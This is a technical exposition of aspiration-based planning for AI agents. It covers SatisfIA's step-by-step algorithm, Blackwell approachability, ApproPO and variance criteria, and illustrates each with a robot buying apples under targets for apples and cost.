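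For the interior target, the probability of visiting the stall on the first day can be anything from 0.2 to 1. One suitable policy always visits the stall on the first day, and on the second day it visits the shop with probability 0.6, visits the stall with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. Memory allows more policies, such as one that draws lots before the first day to decide whether to visit the stall twice (probability 0.6), visit the shop twice (0.3) or do nothing on both days (0.1). Both policies average 4.8 apples for €4.80, but the first yields two, four or six apples and the second yields none, four or eight.

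A target on the boundary of the feasibility set turns the planner into a maximizer, because every boundary point maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, and so does any policy that hits it. A user may set such a target without noticing. "At least four apples for at most €2" overlaps the feasibility set only at the corner (4, 2), although it sounds like a modest request with some leeway. The agent can meet it only by buying two apples a day from a stall. This is hardly extreme behavior in the ordinary sense, but if the way to the stall leads through the neighbor's flowerbeds, no secondary criterion can send the agent elsewhere.

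Interior targets also leave a margin for errors in the world model. Suppose the stall is sold out one day in ten, and on those days the agent comes home with no apples and keeps its money. An average of four apples then costs at least €2.73, so the target (4, 2) is not achievable. The target (4.8, 4.8) is still achievable once the planner corrects its model, because the minimum cost of an average of 4.8 apples rises only from €4 to about €4.58.

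## Finding the free choices at each step of the plan

The planner that Dima and colleagues designed chooses one action at a time instead of picking a whole policy in advance, and it carries forward an aspiration set for the rest of the episode. It uses secondary criteria when it proposes candidate actions.

### One free candidate and its counterweights

The procedure is easiest to follow with one metric. In the apple trip with a target of 2.5 apples, walking can yield 3 to 6 apples on average, the bus 2 to 4, and staying at home none. The planner first proposes any action, called the free candidate, and sets that action's aspiration to the value nearest 2.5 that it can yield. If this value differs from 2.5, the planner also picks a counterweight, an action that can yield a value on the other side of the target, and randomizes between the two so that the average is 2.5. It makes the free candidate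 as likely as the target permits.

| Free candidate | Its aspiration | Counterweight | Chance that the free candidate goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 2.5 | None needed | 1 |
| Walk | 3 | Stay at home (0) | 5/6 |
| Walk | 3 | Bus (2.5) | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | Walk (3) | 1/6 |
| Stay at home | 0 | Bus (2.5) | 0 |

The zeros show that an action can be chosen as the free candidate and still have no chance of being taken. The bus meets the target by itself, so any chance of walking would push the average above 2.5. Secondary criteria can also guide the choice of counterweights, and here that choice determines whether the robot ever walks.

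None of these rows leads to the coin toss between six apples and none. A robot that walks aims for three apples, so it buys one pack. But the same rule can produce another kind of extreme behavior. When the target lies outside an action's range, the planner aims for the nearest end of the range, and from then on it has to act as a minimizer or a maximizer. For example, the robot that walked must buy as few apples as it can, which is harmless at a market but might not be elsewhere. More moderate reference policies would make the ends of the ranges less extreme, but they would also narrow the choice of targets.

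Once the outcome of an action is known, the planner sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in the new range. For the bus, 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives, the robot aims for 3.75 apples, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, and buys the second pack with probability 1/4. If the bus fails, the only possible aspiration is zero. The expected number of apples is 2/3 · 3.75 = 2.5, as required.

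### Several metrics

With d metrics, an action can miss the target in many directions, so the planner uses d + 1 other actions to offset the miss. It draws a line from the center of its aspiration set to each corner of the current reference simplex. For each corner, it collects the actions whose own simplex touches that line (the directional action set) and picks one of them. At least one action always qualifies, because the reference policy for that corner takes it.

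The planner now has d + 2 candidates. For each one, it slides a copy of the aspiration set until the copy fits inside the action's simplex, shrinking it if necessary. A linear program then finds probabilities that keep the mixture of copies inside the original set and make the free candidate's probability as large as possible. A solution always exists because the center lies inside the reference simplex, so some weighting of the moves toward the corners cancels them out, even if the free candidate gets no weight.

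In the two-day shopping plan, suppose the target is (4.5, 4.5), or 4.5 apples for €4.50, and the reference policies are the three corner policies. On the first day, only the stall's triangle contains the target, so the planner can go to the stall with certainty. It has no alternative. The stall is the only directional action toward the corner (4, 2), and because it meets the target exactly, the linear program gives any other proposal a probability of zero. On the second day, the robot still needs an average of 2.5 apples for €3.50, which fixes the probabilities at 0.3125 for doing nothing, 0.125 for the stall and 0.5625 for the shop.

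The target (4, 6) leaves more choice than (4.5, 4.5). The robot can go to the shop on either day and do nothing on the other, and the free candidate determines which day it goes. This is surprising because (4, 6) lies on the boundary of the feasibility set, while (4.5, 4.5) lies inside it and can be met by more policies. However, the algorithm makes only some of those policies available to the secondary criteria.

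### Freedom now or freedom later

An aspiration set with some width gives the linear program slack, which the planner can use early or late. Suppose the household accepts 2 to 3 apples and the free candidate is walking. The table shows the effect of limiting the copies to a fraction r of the original set's width.

| r | Aspiration after walking | Chance of walking, with the bus as counterweight | Chance of walking, with staying at home as counterweight | Highest chance of buying two packs after walking |
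|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 3 to 3.5 | 1/3 | 6/7 | 1/6 |
| 0 | Exactly 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Smaller copies are easier to fit into the original set, so the free candidate becomes more likely. But the robot then reaches the market with a narrower aspiration and less choice about what to buy.

Dima and colleagues suggest a shrinking schedule that caps the size of the copies at

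r_max(s) = (1 − 1/T(s))^(1/d),

where T(s) is the number of steps left. The volume of a copy is proportional to r^d, so each step removes at least a share 1/T of the current volume. If nothing else forces the set to shrink, a ten-step episode leaves 90% of the original volume after the first step, 80% after the second and a single point after the last. The apple trip has two steps, which gives r = 1/2 at the start.

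This schedule uses the freedom evenly, but if the dangerous decisions come early, as when a robot chooses a route before making a routine purchase, it makes sense to shrink the set faster at the start.

The planner could also clip the copies, cutting off whatever doesn't fit, instead of shrinking them. Clipping leaves larger sets, but each cut can add up to d + 1 new sides, and the number of corners may grow very large.

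### What the guarantee covers

The proof that the planner can fulfill any aspiration set overlapping its starting simplex relies on two conditions that the planner maintains at every step. First, the average of the candidate actions' aspirations, weighted by the actions' probabilities, must lie inside the current aspiration set. Second, for each action, the immediate change in the metrics plus the next state's aspiration, averaged over the possible next states, must lie inside that action's aspiration. The proof works backward from the end of the episode, where nothing remains to achieve, to show that under these conditions the planner fulfills every aspiration it sets itself, including the first.

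The argument holds for any method of proposing candidates. The guarantee would still hold if the criterion favored the most harmful action available, so it does not protect against a bad criterion.

The guarantee depends on a finite world without recurring states, reference simplices that don't collapse, and a correct world model. If the model is wrong and the bus arrives only half the time, the robot that aims for 3.75 apples at the market brings home 1.875 on average instead of 2.5.

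Each step takes a modest amount of computation. When the aspiration set is a simplex, choosing an action takes time on the order of d⁴ times the number of actions, and updating the aspiration takes time on the order of d³, both multiplied by a factor for numerical precision. Neither time depends on the number of states, but the bounds grow with the number of corners of the aspiration set. A box of event probabilities has 2^d corners, or 1,024 for ten events.

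Some criteria, such as the variance of the Total, depend on the planner's later actions, so computing them requires the probabilities of those actions. A second version of the algorithm therefore computes the probability of every action instead of drawing one candidate per direction. It averages the aspirations within each direction before solving the linear program. This avoids a separate calculation for each of up to |A|^(d+2) combinations of candidates, where |A| is the number of actions.

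### Expected and realized Totals

The household in the shopping plan accepts 4 to 6 apples for at most €6. The target (4.5, 4.5) is well inside this range, but the robot that goes to the stall on the first day finishes at (2, 1), (4, 2) or (6, 7). Only (4, 2) is acceptable, and it comes up in 12.5% of runs. No policy with the same average does worse. The best one keeps 87.5% of runs inside the range:

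| Policy | Average | Runs inside the acceptable range | Results outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall, then the second-day mixture | (4.5, 4.5) | 12.5% | (2, 1) and (6, 7) |
| Lottery: stall twice (0.5625), shop once (0.3125) or shop twice (0.125) | (4.5, 4.5) | 87.5% | (8, 12) |
| Stall twice | (4, 2) | 100% | None |

All three policies fulfill the household's aspiration set, so the planner uses the secondary criteria to choose among them. Counting successful runs isn't enough, because the table shows that the lottery misses less often than the first policy, but the household pays €12 when it does. The only policy that never misses is at a corner of the feasibility set, so preferring reliable results can lead the planner to extreme outcomes. A planner that has already narrowed its aspiration to the point (4.5, 4.5) can no longer choose the policy that never misses.

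Some of the spread comes from luck that the planner doesn't correct. Suppose the target is two apples. A neighbor brings either none or two, with equal probability, and the robot can then buy up to two more. The robot could hit the target every time by buying two if the neighbor brings none and nothing otherwise. But the range of possible purchases is the same in both cases, so the algorithm sets the same aspiration for the purchase, one apple, and the household ends up with one or three. With a single-point target, no choice of candidate action can change this.

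Dima and colleagues illustrate the process with one run in a five-by-five grid, where an agent moves for ten steps and each square adds random amounts to two metrics. Under the shrinking schedule, the final point was inside the original aspiration set. They say this happened "in this case", and the guarantee doesn't ensure it for other runs.

Researchers who study multi-objective decisions use the term "scalarised expected returns" (SER) for judging the average result and "expected scalarised returns" (ESR) for judging each run separately. Aspirations about the expected Total follow SER. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) recommends SER for repeated tasks such as commuting, but not for one-off choices such as a medical treatment.

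Refining the averages does not ensure that each episode ends inside the acceptable range. For example, three ways of shopping all average (4, 6). The robot can toss a coin each day to choose between going to the shop and doing nothing, toss once and do the same thing on both days, or toss once and do the opposite on the second day. Each policy goes to the shop with probability 1/2 on each day, but the first ends inside the acceptable range half the time, the second never and the third always. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) makes the general point that no statistic that is linear in the occupancy measure can distinguish a goal about each episode from a goal about the average.

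They also show the effect in trained agents. In Craftax, a survival game, they penalized agents for acts such as killing harmless creatures. Four training methods looked the same on a plot of average reward against average violations. At similar average reward, with a budget of one violation per episode, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.04 violations for agents trained on each episode's own total, 1.14 for agents with a limit on average violations, and 2.20 for agents trained on a weighted sum.

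The gap can be much larger. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested standard safe-learning algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Most exceeded the budget even on average. One, constrained policy optimization, averaged a cost of 19 on one task, but 139 across its worst tenth of episodes. These agents maximize reward under a constraint, so the figures don't carry over to an aspiration-based planner, but the constraint has the same form as a cap on an expected Total.

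A user can ask for reliability directly by using an event metric to require a high probability that the run ends inside the acceptable range. The planner's states must then include the running totals, since whether the robot should go to the shop on the second day depends on what it bought on the first. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) takes a similar approach with learning agents, whose policies can depend on the remaining budget.

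This can take more computation than minimizing expected cost, which a planner can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) proves that deciding whether some policy stays within a budget with a given probability is PSPACE-complete, even when no state recurs. No polynomial-time method is known for any PSPACE-complete problem. A planner can solve the budget problem by tracking the running cost, which takes time polynomial in the size of the budget. That is manageable for €6 but not when the planner has to count millions of small units.

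A stricter requirement also doesn't help if no good policy meets it. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of tighter constraints on a navigation task crowded with hazards. Reward fell toward zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still used more than five times the budget. But in two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the results differed because of how often an agent can produce episodes that are both safe and successful.

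## Reaching the set when the environment is unknown or adversarial

A planner that calculates expected Totals from a model can miss its aspiration set if the model is wrong, or if other agents react to its behavior in ways the model leaves out. Approachability theory covers agents that face the same kind of decision repeatedly. Such an agent uses its results so far to steer their average toward the acceptable set, without predicting what will happen next.

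### Blackwell's theorem

The theory began with Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), which studied a repeated two-player game in which each round's payoff is a vector. The first player wants the average payoff to come as close as desired to a target set, whatever the opponent does. If some strategy guarantees this, the set is called approachable.

*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with a small game, adapted here to the household's robot. Each morning the robot buys x apples without knowing y, the number the household will eat that day. Both numbers lie between 0 and 4. The payoff is (x, y), and the target is the diagonal x = y, where purchases match consumption. If the robot knew y, it could buy y apples. Since no single purchase suits every y, it cannot guarantee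 a payoff on the diagonal in any one round, but over many rounds it can bring the average payoff to the diagonal.

Blackwell's theorem gives two equivalent tests of whether a closed convex target set is approachable. The first uses half-spaces, where a half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a plane in three dimensions. For every half-space that contains the target set, the player must have an action, possibly random, that keeps the expected payoff in that half-space whatever the opponent does. The second test requires that, for every way the opponent might randomize, the player has a response whose expected payoff lies in the target set.

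Abernethy and colleagues explain why the tests agree. When payoffs are single numbers, the minimax theorem implies that a player gains nothing from knowing the opponent's probabilities in advance. For a half-space, only the payoff's position along one direction matters, so the vector game reduces to a game with single-number payoffs. If the player can respond to every opponent, then for each half-space it has one action that works against every opponent. Conversely, if the player has no good response to some opponent behavior, the payoffs available against that behavior form a convex set that doesn't touch the target. A line separates the two sets, and the half-space on the target's side fails the test.

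### Steering the average

The half-space test also yields a strategy. After each round, the player finds c, the point of the target set nearest to the running average r̄. It then chooses the action x that minimizes

max_y (r̄ − c) · r(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the expected payoff. If the set is approachable, this puts the next expected payoff on the target's side of the line that passes through c at right angles to r̄ − c. If the average is already in the set, the player may do anything.

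Suppose the robot buys two apples on the first day and then follows the rule:

| Day | Bought | Eaten | Running average | Distance from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | (2, 3) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | (3, 2.5) | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | (2, 2.67) | 0.47 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | (2.5, 2.25) | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2.2) | 0.14 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | (2.33, 2.17) | 0.12 |

After the first day, the nearest point to (2, 3) is (2.5, 2.5), so r̄ − c is (−0.5, 0.5). The robot has to minimize the largest possible value of 0.5(y − x), so it buys as many apples as it can. Whenever it has bought too many, it buys none.

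*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) gives the general guarantee. If the target contains the zero vector and no payoff vector is longer than L, the distance after T rounds is at most 2L/√T. The bound follows from tracking the accumulated error, which is the distance multiplied by the number of rounds. The next payoff lies on the target's side of the line, so it can push the error sideways but not further outward. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of the error then grows by at most (2L)² per round. After T rounds the error is at most 2L√T, and dividing by T gives the bound.

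In the apple game, the bound after 100 days is about 1.1, but the actual distance is at most 0.03 because the robot's total purchases never differ from total consumption by more than four apples.

Although the household's appetite is moderate, the robot buys either four apples or none after the first day, because it guards against days on which the household eats nothing or eats four. Less extreme purchases can reach the same target. For example, the robot could buy two apples on the first day and after that buy whatever the household ate the day before. Over the six days it would buy 2, 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2 apples. Its total purchases would never differ from total consumption by more than two apples, which is a better guarantee than the steering rule gives.

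A wider target also lets the robot act more moderately. If the household accepts a difference of up to one apple between the two averages, the robot can buy zero or one apple when it has bought too many, and three or four when it has bought too few. While the average is inside the set, the robot can buy any number. Blackwell's rule doesn't determine these choices, so the robot could use a secondary criterion to make them.

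The freedom inside the set can also be dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most 0.1 collisions per day on average. After 1,000 days without a collision, it could have one every day for 111 days before its average passed the limit, and until then the steering rule would not react. The theorem also assumes that every round offers the same possibilities. Later rounds cannot offset an accident that ends the game or permanently worsens it.

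Blackwell's rule doesn't require a forecast of the opponent's moves, but the player must know the payoff function. Mannor, Perchet and Stoltz (2014), in *Approachability in Unknown Games*, drop this requirement, so the player no longer knows how close to the target it can get. They prove that no strategy can always come as close as the best fixed way of randomizing would have come in hindsight. An opponent can make one way of playing right for a long time and then switch, leaving the player too far behind to catch up. Their strategy achieves somewhat weaker aims.

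Real environments are often less hostile than the theorem allows for. *Opportunistic* approachability is meant to take advantage of this by converging to a smaller set if the opponent uses only some of its possible actions. According to *Efficient Opportunistic Approachability* (2026), an earlier algorithm that does this converges slowly and requires heavy computation.

### ApproPO: steering a learning agent

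Approachability is closely related to no-regret learning, in which an algorithm makes repeated decisions and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. Abernethy and colleagues prove that a no-regret algorithm for linear losses can run an approachability strategy by choosing the directions in which to steer, and that an approachability strategy can also be converted into such an algorithm.

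In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019) use this connection in ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimization). The agent learns by trial and error in an unknown environment with no opponent. At each step it observes a vector of measurements, and it aims to bring their expected discounted sum, in which later steps count for less, into a convex set of acceptable values. ApproPO adds an artificial opponent that picks the direction in which the agent misses this set.

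The method starts by rewriting distance as a maximum. Let z be the expected measurement vector of a policy, and let the target C be a convex cone, a convex set that contains every nonnegative multiple of its points. Then

dist(z, C) = max_λ λ · z,

where λ ranges over vectors of length at most 1 that satisfy λ · x ≤ 0 for every x in C. In the two-day shopping plan, for example, the target might be to spend no more euros than the number of apples bought. Going to the shop on both days yields eight apples for €12, which is 4/√2, or about 2.8, away from the target. The λ that gives this maximum is (−1, 1)/√2.

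To get close to the target, the agent needs a policy that makes the largest λ · z as small as possible. ApproPO solves this min-max problem as a repeated game between the policy and λ. In each round, λ defines an ordinary scalar reward, r = −λ · z, where z now stands for the measurements at one step. In the shopping example, the reward is apples minus euros, up to a constant factor. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy for this reward, and ApproPO estimates that policy's measurements. It then moves λ a small step in the direction of those measurements, so that whatever the policy did too much of is penalized more in the next round.

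After T rounds, ApproPO returns a mixed policy. Before each episode, the agent draws one of the T policies at random and then follows it to the end. A lottery over d + 1 policies would be enough for d metrics, but ApproPO keeps them all. The mixture's distance from the target exceeds the smallest achievable distance by at most

(B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here B bounds the length of a measurement vector, γ is the discount factor, ε₀ is the error in finding the best policy, and ε₁ is the error in estimating its measurements. If B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is about 100/√T, so the bound guarantees a distance of 0.1 only after a million rounds, each of which requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. In practice, the researchers stop once the estimated average is close enough to the target. They extend the method from cones to any bounded convex set by adding a measurement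 with a constant total.

The guarantee applies to the mixture, so its component policies may be extreme. In the version with a *best-response oracle*, each policy maximizes a scalar reward as far as the learning algorithm can. With the target (4.8, 4.8) in the shopping plan, exact maximization would produce only the three corner policies, apart from ties. The mixture would approach a lottery over them, so the agent would meet a moderate goal by switching between policies that each maximize a reward.

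A second version uses a *positive-response oracle*, which only has to return a policy that is good enough. If the problem is feasible, any policy with a scalar reward of at least zero, within the margin of error, is good enough. For the target of spending no more euros than apples bought, a best response visits the stall on both days, but a single visit is also good enough. The bound on the distance to the target stays the same. This oracle is a satisficer for the scalar reward, so it can stop short of an extreme, but it may also return a policy that maximizes the reward. To choose the mildest of the adequate policies, the designer would have to add a secondary criterion.

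### The Mars rover test

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested the good-enough version on a small grid that represents the surface of Mars. A rover starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner without hitting rocks. With probability 0.05, a random action replaces the one the rover chose. An episode ends when the rover hits a rock, reaches the goal or has taken 300 steps, and each step slightly reduces the reward.

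To meet the target, the rover had to keep its discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2 and obtain a reward of at least −0.17. A second variant also required diversity, meaning that the distribution of the rover's visits to cells had to be within a distance of 0.12 of a uniform distribution over the rock-free cells in the upper right triangle. For comparison, the researchers ran RCPO, an algorithm that maximizes reward subject to the same limit on the probability of hitting a rock.

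Over 25 runs, both variants of ApproPO on average met the limit on rocks and reached a reward similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 steps of experience, roughly as many as RCPO needed. The second variant also spread the rover's visits more widely. ApproPO includes this diversity of behavior along the way in its goal, whereas RCPO cannot require it. Adding this requirement lengthens the list of measurements, so λ grows from 2 entries to 66.

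The result is preliminary evidence from one small grid, with the best learning rate chosen for each method. A 20% chance of a crash is also a loose safety standard, and the limit applies only to the mixture as a whole. If half the policies hit a rock 35% of the time and the other half 5%, the mixture meets the limit exactly. The limit also doesn't cover crashes during training.

### Opponents in tasks with many steps

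ApproPO assumes a non-adversarial environment. *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) allows an opponent whose actions influence both the payoffs and the next state, a setting it calls a vector-valued Markov game. The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to explore while also steering toward the set.

At the start of each episode, their algorithm picks a direction and plans for the resulting scalar game, using its current estimates of the transition probabilities. It makes rarely tried actions look better than the estimates suggest, which encourages the agent to explore them. After the episode, it updates the estimates, the average return and the direction. With high probability, the distance from the target after K episodes is at most on the order of

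δ + √(min(d, S) · d · H⁴ · S · A · B / K),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of metrics, S the number of states and H the number of steps per episode, while A and B are the numbers of actions open to the agent and the opponent. The term δ is zero if the target is approachable. Otherwise it measures how far the target would have to expand to become approachable, and the algorithm doesn't need to know it in advance. An episode twice as long requires up to 16 times as many episodes for the same bound.

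One version of the algorithm avoids computing the nearest point of the target set. According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025), this computation often makes Blackwell's original strategy impractical.

If the opponent's policy is fixed, Yu and colleagues' method can also minimize a convex function of the average return while approaching the target. This resembles a secondary criterion, but a function of the average alone cannot favor predictable results. Minimizing it can also push the agent to the edge of what it can achieve. For example, if the household in the shopping plan wants to spend as little as possible, it ends up at the corner (4, 2).

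Their games restart from the same state in every episode. Continuous operation has no episodes, so earlier algorithms update the direction whenever the system returns to one particular state. In a building where temperature and humidity vary continuously, an exact return has probability zero. *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) presents a method that instead updates the direction when the system re-enters a region after a minimum number of steps. The paper applies the method to heating, ventilation and humidity control, treating weather and occupancy as the opponent.

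Their bound allows the average to stay outside the target by an amount that depends on errors in learning, the class of policies, tracking the direction and the choice of region. It also assumes that the system tends to drift back to the region under every policy the agent might try and every disturbance. This assumption can hold for reversible problems, such as a room getting too cold, but it fails for irreversible damage, such as the room burning down.

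### Approximate choices and gradient equilibrium

Blackwell's rule requires the player to solve an optimization problem in every round, and for some sets of actions no efficient exact method is known. In *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, Garber and Massalha (2025) study what a player can guarantee with approximate solutions. In their simplest example, the player chooses any x from 1 to α, the payoff is (x, 1), and the target is the point (1, 1). An approximation algorithm with ratio α may always return x = α, so the payoff stays at (α, 1), which is neither the target nor the scaled target (α, α).

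They solve this by treating payoffs as losses and assuming that a smaller loss is never worse. The player can then approach the set of vectors that are no larger in any entry than some point of the scaled target. If approximation affects both players' actions, the scaling factor is the player's approximation ratio divided by the opponent's, so ratios of 2 and 1/2 multiply the permitted losses by four. The distance to this set still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

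This suits budgets but not aspiration sets with two-sided limits. A factor of 2 would widen the interval from four to six apples to anything from zero to twelve. Aspiration-based designs also try to avoid one-way preferences like the assumption that less is never worse.

Lee and colleagues link approachability to gradient equilibrium, a condition under which the average gradient of a sequence of losses tends to zero. Suppose the household wants enough apples in stock on 90% of days. The robot can raise its stock level by nine small, fixed units after each day with a shortage and lower it by one unit after each day without one. If the level stays bounded, the increases and decreases must balance in the long run, so shortages occur on 10% of days. This balance is gradient equilibrium for a loss that statisticians use to estimate percentiles.

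Any gradient equilibrium problem is an approachability problem, with the negative gradients as payoffs and zero as the target. Lee and colleagues prove that algorithms for either problem can solve the other without converging more slowly. They also derive gradient equilibrium algorithms whose error bounds hold over every interval of time. These bounds limit how much a long period of good performance can mask a later bad one, but they are weak over short intervals.

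### Target sets for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learned from people's judgments scores the answers. With several reward models, such as one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, the usual approach is to maximize a weighted sum. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, define a target set instead:

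(Σ_i α_i z_i^p)^(1/p) ≥ c.

Here z_i is the average reward for objective i, minus a penalty for departing from the original model, and α_i is its weight. The exponent p, which is at most 1, controls how much one objective can compensate for another. At p = 1 the left side is a weighted sum, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the smallest z_i. In each round, the algorithm projects the average reward vector onto the target set to find a direction, then optimizes the weighted sum for that direction. To satisfy several groups of users, it can use the intersection of their target sets.

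Xiong and Singh tested a simplified version on LLAMA2-7B, a small language model from 2023. They first trained a separate policy for each objective, then combined the policies in new proportions over seven rounds, estimating rewards from 100 samples. With harmlessness and helpfulness weighted equally, their method ended 0.015 from the target set, compared with 0.078 for the best of three other methods. For harmlessness and humor, it beat one competitor by at most 0.003 at two of five weightings, and at another it was slightly farther from the target set than that competitor. None of the methods reached the target set in these comparisons.

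These target sets have no upper limit, so the model may keep increasing every reward. Xiong and Singh point out that if c is the highest achievable value, reaching the set is the same as maximizing the combined reward. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) also uses approachability to maximize. Its payoff vector records how much better each action would have been than the current policy, and the target requires every entry to be zero or less, so an agent that reaches it has found an optimal policy. Approachability therefore keeps an agent moderate only if the target set excludes the extremes.

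The theorem's guarantee also weakens when the policy is a neural network. Paxton (2026) notes in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that the classical result assumes exact best responses, while developers optimize a non-convex network using learned estimates of value. Widely used training pipelines don't run approachability algorithms at all. Bounds like ApproPO's add an inexact oracle's error to the distance from the target set, but nobody can yet guarantee that this error is small for a large network. For now, developers have to measure how close a trained model comes to its target set, as Xiong and Singh did.

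## Preferring actions with predictable outcomes

A planner that only has to get an average right may produce results that are rarely close to that average. An obvious remedy is a secondary criterion that favors predictable results. The usual measure of unpredictability is the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its own mean:

Var(τ) = E[‖τ − Eτ‖²] = E[‖τ‖²] − ‖Eτ‖².

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, which for a single metric is the absolute value of the number. The first part of the right-hand side, the average of the squared Total, is called the second moment.

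Three policies described earlier all average 2.5 apples. The coin toss between buying two packs and staying at home has a variance of 8.75, and the bus policy has a variance of 4.25. Walking to buy one pack five times out of six has a variance of 1.25, the lowest possible for this average. Minimizing variance therefore leads to the policy that the household would probably want. A lottery between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect would have a very high variance, because both results are far from the average temperature.

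### A cheap estimate and an exact calculation

To calculate the variance, the planner has to anticipate its own later actions. The SatisfIA team proposes a cheaper criterion for a single metric, the squared deviation of aspiration:

SDA(s, a) = (e(s, a) − e(s))² / (V_max(s) − V_min(s))².

Here e(s) is the current target, e(s, a) is the aspiration the planner would adopt after action a, and the denominator is the squared width of the achievable range. For several metrics, Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions whose aspiration sets have a small Hausdorff distance from the current one, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set.

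The estimate works because a planner that mixes two actions with different aspirations creates at least as much variance as the average squared deviation of those aspirations from the target. For the robot that either walks or stays at home, this minimum is 5/6 · 0.5² + 1/6 · 2.5² = 1.25, which is the whole variance because nothing uncertain happens afterward. For the bus, the minimum is zero because the bus alone can meet the target of 2.5, but the true variance is 4.25. A planner that minimized this easily computed estimate would take the bus, and the household would have no apples a third of the time.

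The estimate is better at detecting randomness that the planner creates for itself. *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* has an example in which an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end up with one. This target is the midpoint of the achievable range, 0 to 2. Suppose the agent also sets each action's aspiration at the midpoint of that action's range, which gives 0.5 for buying nothing on the first day and 1.5 for buying an apple. It then has to toss a coin to average one apple. Whichever action it takes, it aims for half an apple on the second day, so it tosses again. It ends up with 0, 1 or 2 apples with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, although it could have had exactly one every time.

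SatisfIA's planners avoid this by keeping each action's aspiration as close to the target as its range allows. The agent then aims for one apple in total whichever action it takes first, so it aims to buy an apple on the second day only if it didn't buy one on the first.

For an exact calculation, Dima and colleagues work backward through the second moment M:

M(s, a) = E[‖f‖² + 2 f · v(s′) + M(s′)],

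Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − ‖v(s, a)‖².

Here f is the change in the metrics during this step, v is the expected Total still to come, and M(s′) is averaged over the actions the planner might take next. The formula expands the square of "this step plus the rest". For example, a robot that takes the bus with a target of 2.5 buys one pack at the market with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4, so the second moment there is 9 · 3/4 + 36 · 1/4 = 15.75. The bus arrives with probability 2/3, so the second moment at home is 10.5. Subtracting 2.5² gives a variance of 4.25.

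With several metrics, this formula adds squared apples to squared euros, so a change of units can change which policy it favors. In the two-day shopping plan, for example, two policies both average 4.5 apples for €4.50. The policy that starts at the stall has a variance of 3.25 in apples and 8.125 in euros, for a sum of 11.375. The lottery over fixed plans has variances of 1.75 and 11.25, for a sum of 13, so the formula favors the first policy, which has the lower sum. If the planner recorded spending in units of ten euros, the sums would be 3.33 and 1.86, and the formula would favor the lottery.

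Dividing each metric by its achievable range, as the low-compute estimate does, removes the dependence on units. But each metric's weight then depends on its range. If a very expensive shop opened nearby, the range of possible spending would widen and a given variation in spending would count for less, even if the robot never went there.

### Why the most predictable plan is hard to find

The recursion quickly gives the variance of a known policy, but finding the policy with the lowest variance is much harder. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) prove that even deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard.

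The proof turns a number puzzle into a planning problem. The agent is given a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5 and 8. With probability 1/2, the episode ends immediately with a Total of zero. Otherwise, the agent must add or subtract each number in the list. The variance of the Total is zero only if this sum is also certain to be zero, so the agent must split the list into two groups with equal sums, here 3 + 5 and 8. This is easy for three small numbers, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every long list of large numbers.

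The problem is easier if the Totals are whole numbers of moderate size and the planner includes the running total in its states. The mean and the second moment are then both linear in the occupation measure, so a linear program can find the lowest second moment for a given mean, and therefore the lowest variance. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers. This method suits an aspiration that fixes the mean at a single value. If the mean may vary, Mannor and Tsitsiklis offer only an approximation, which repeats the calculation for many narrow ranges of the mean. For policies that ignore the running total, the problem stays NP-hard even when the numbers are small.

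*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the finite-horizon case of the problem as still lacking an efficient solution, although it matters for tasks such as managing inventories and choosing investments over several periods.

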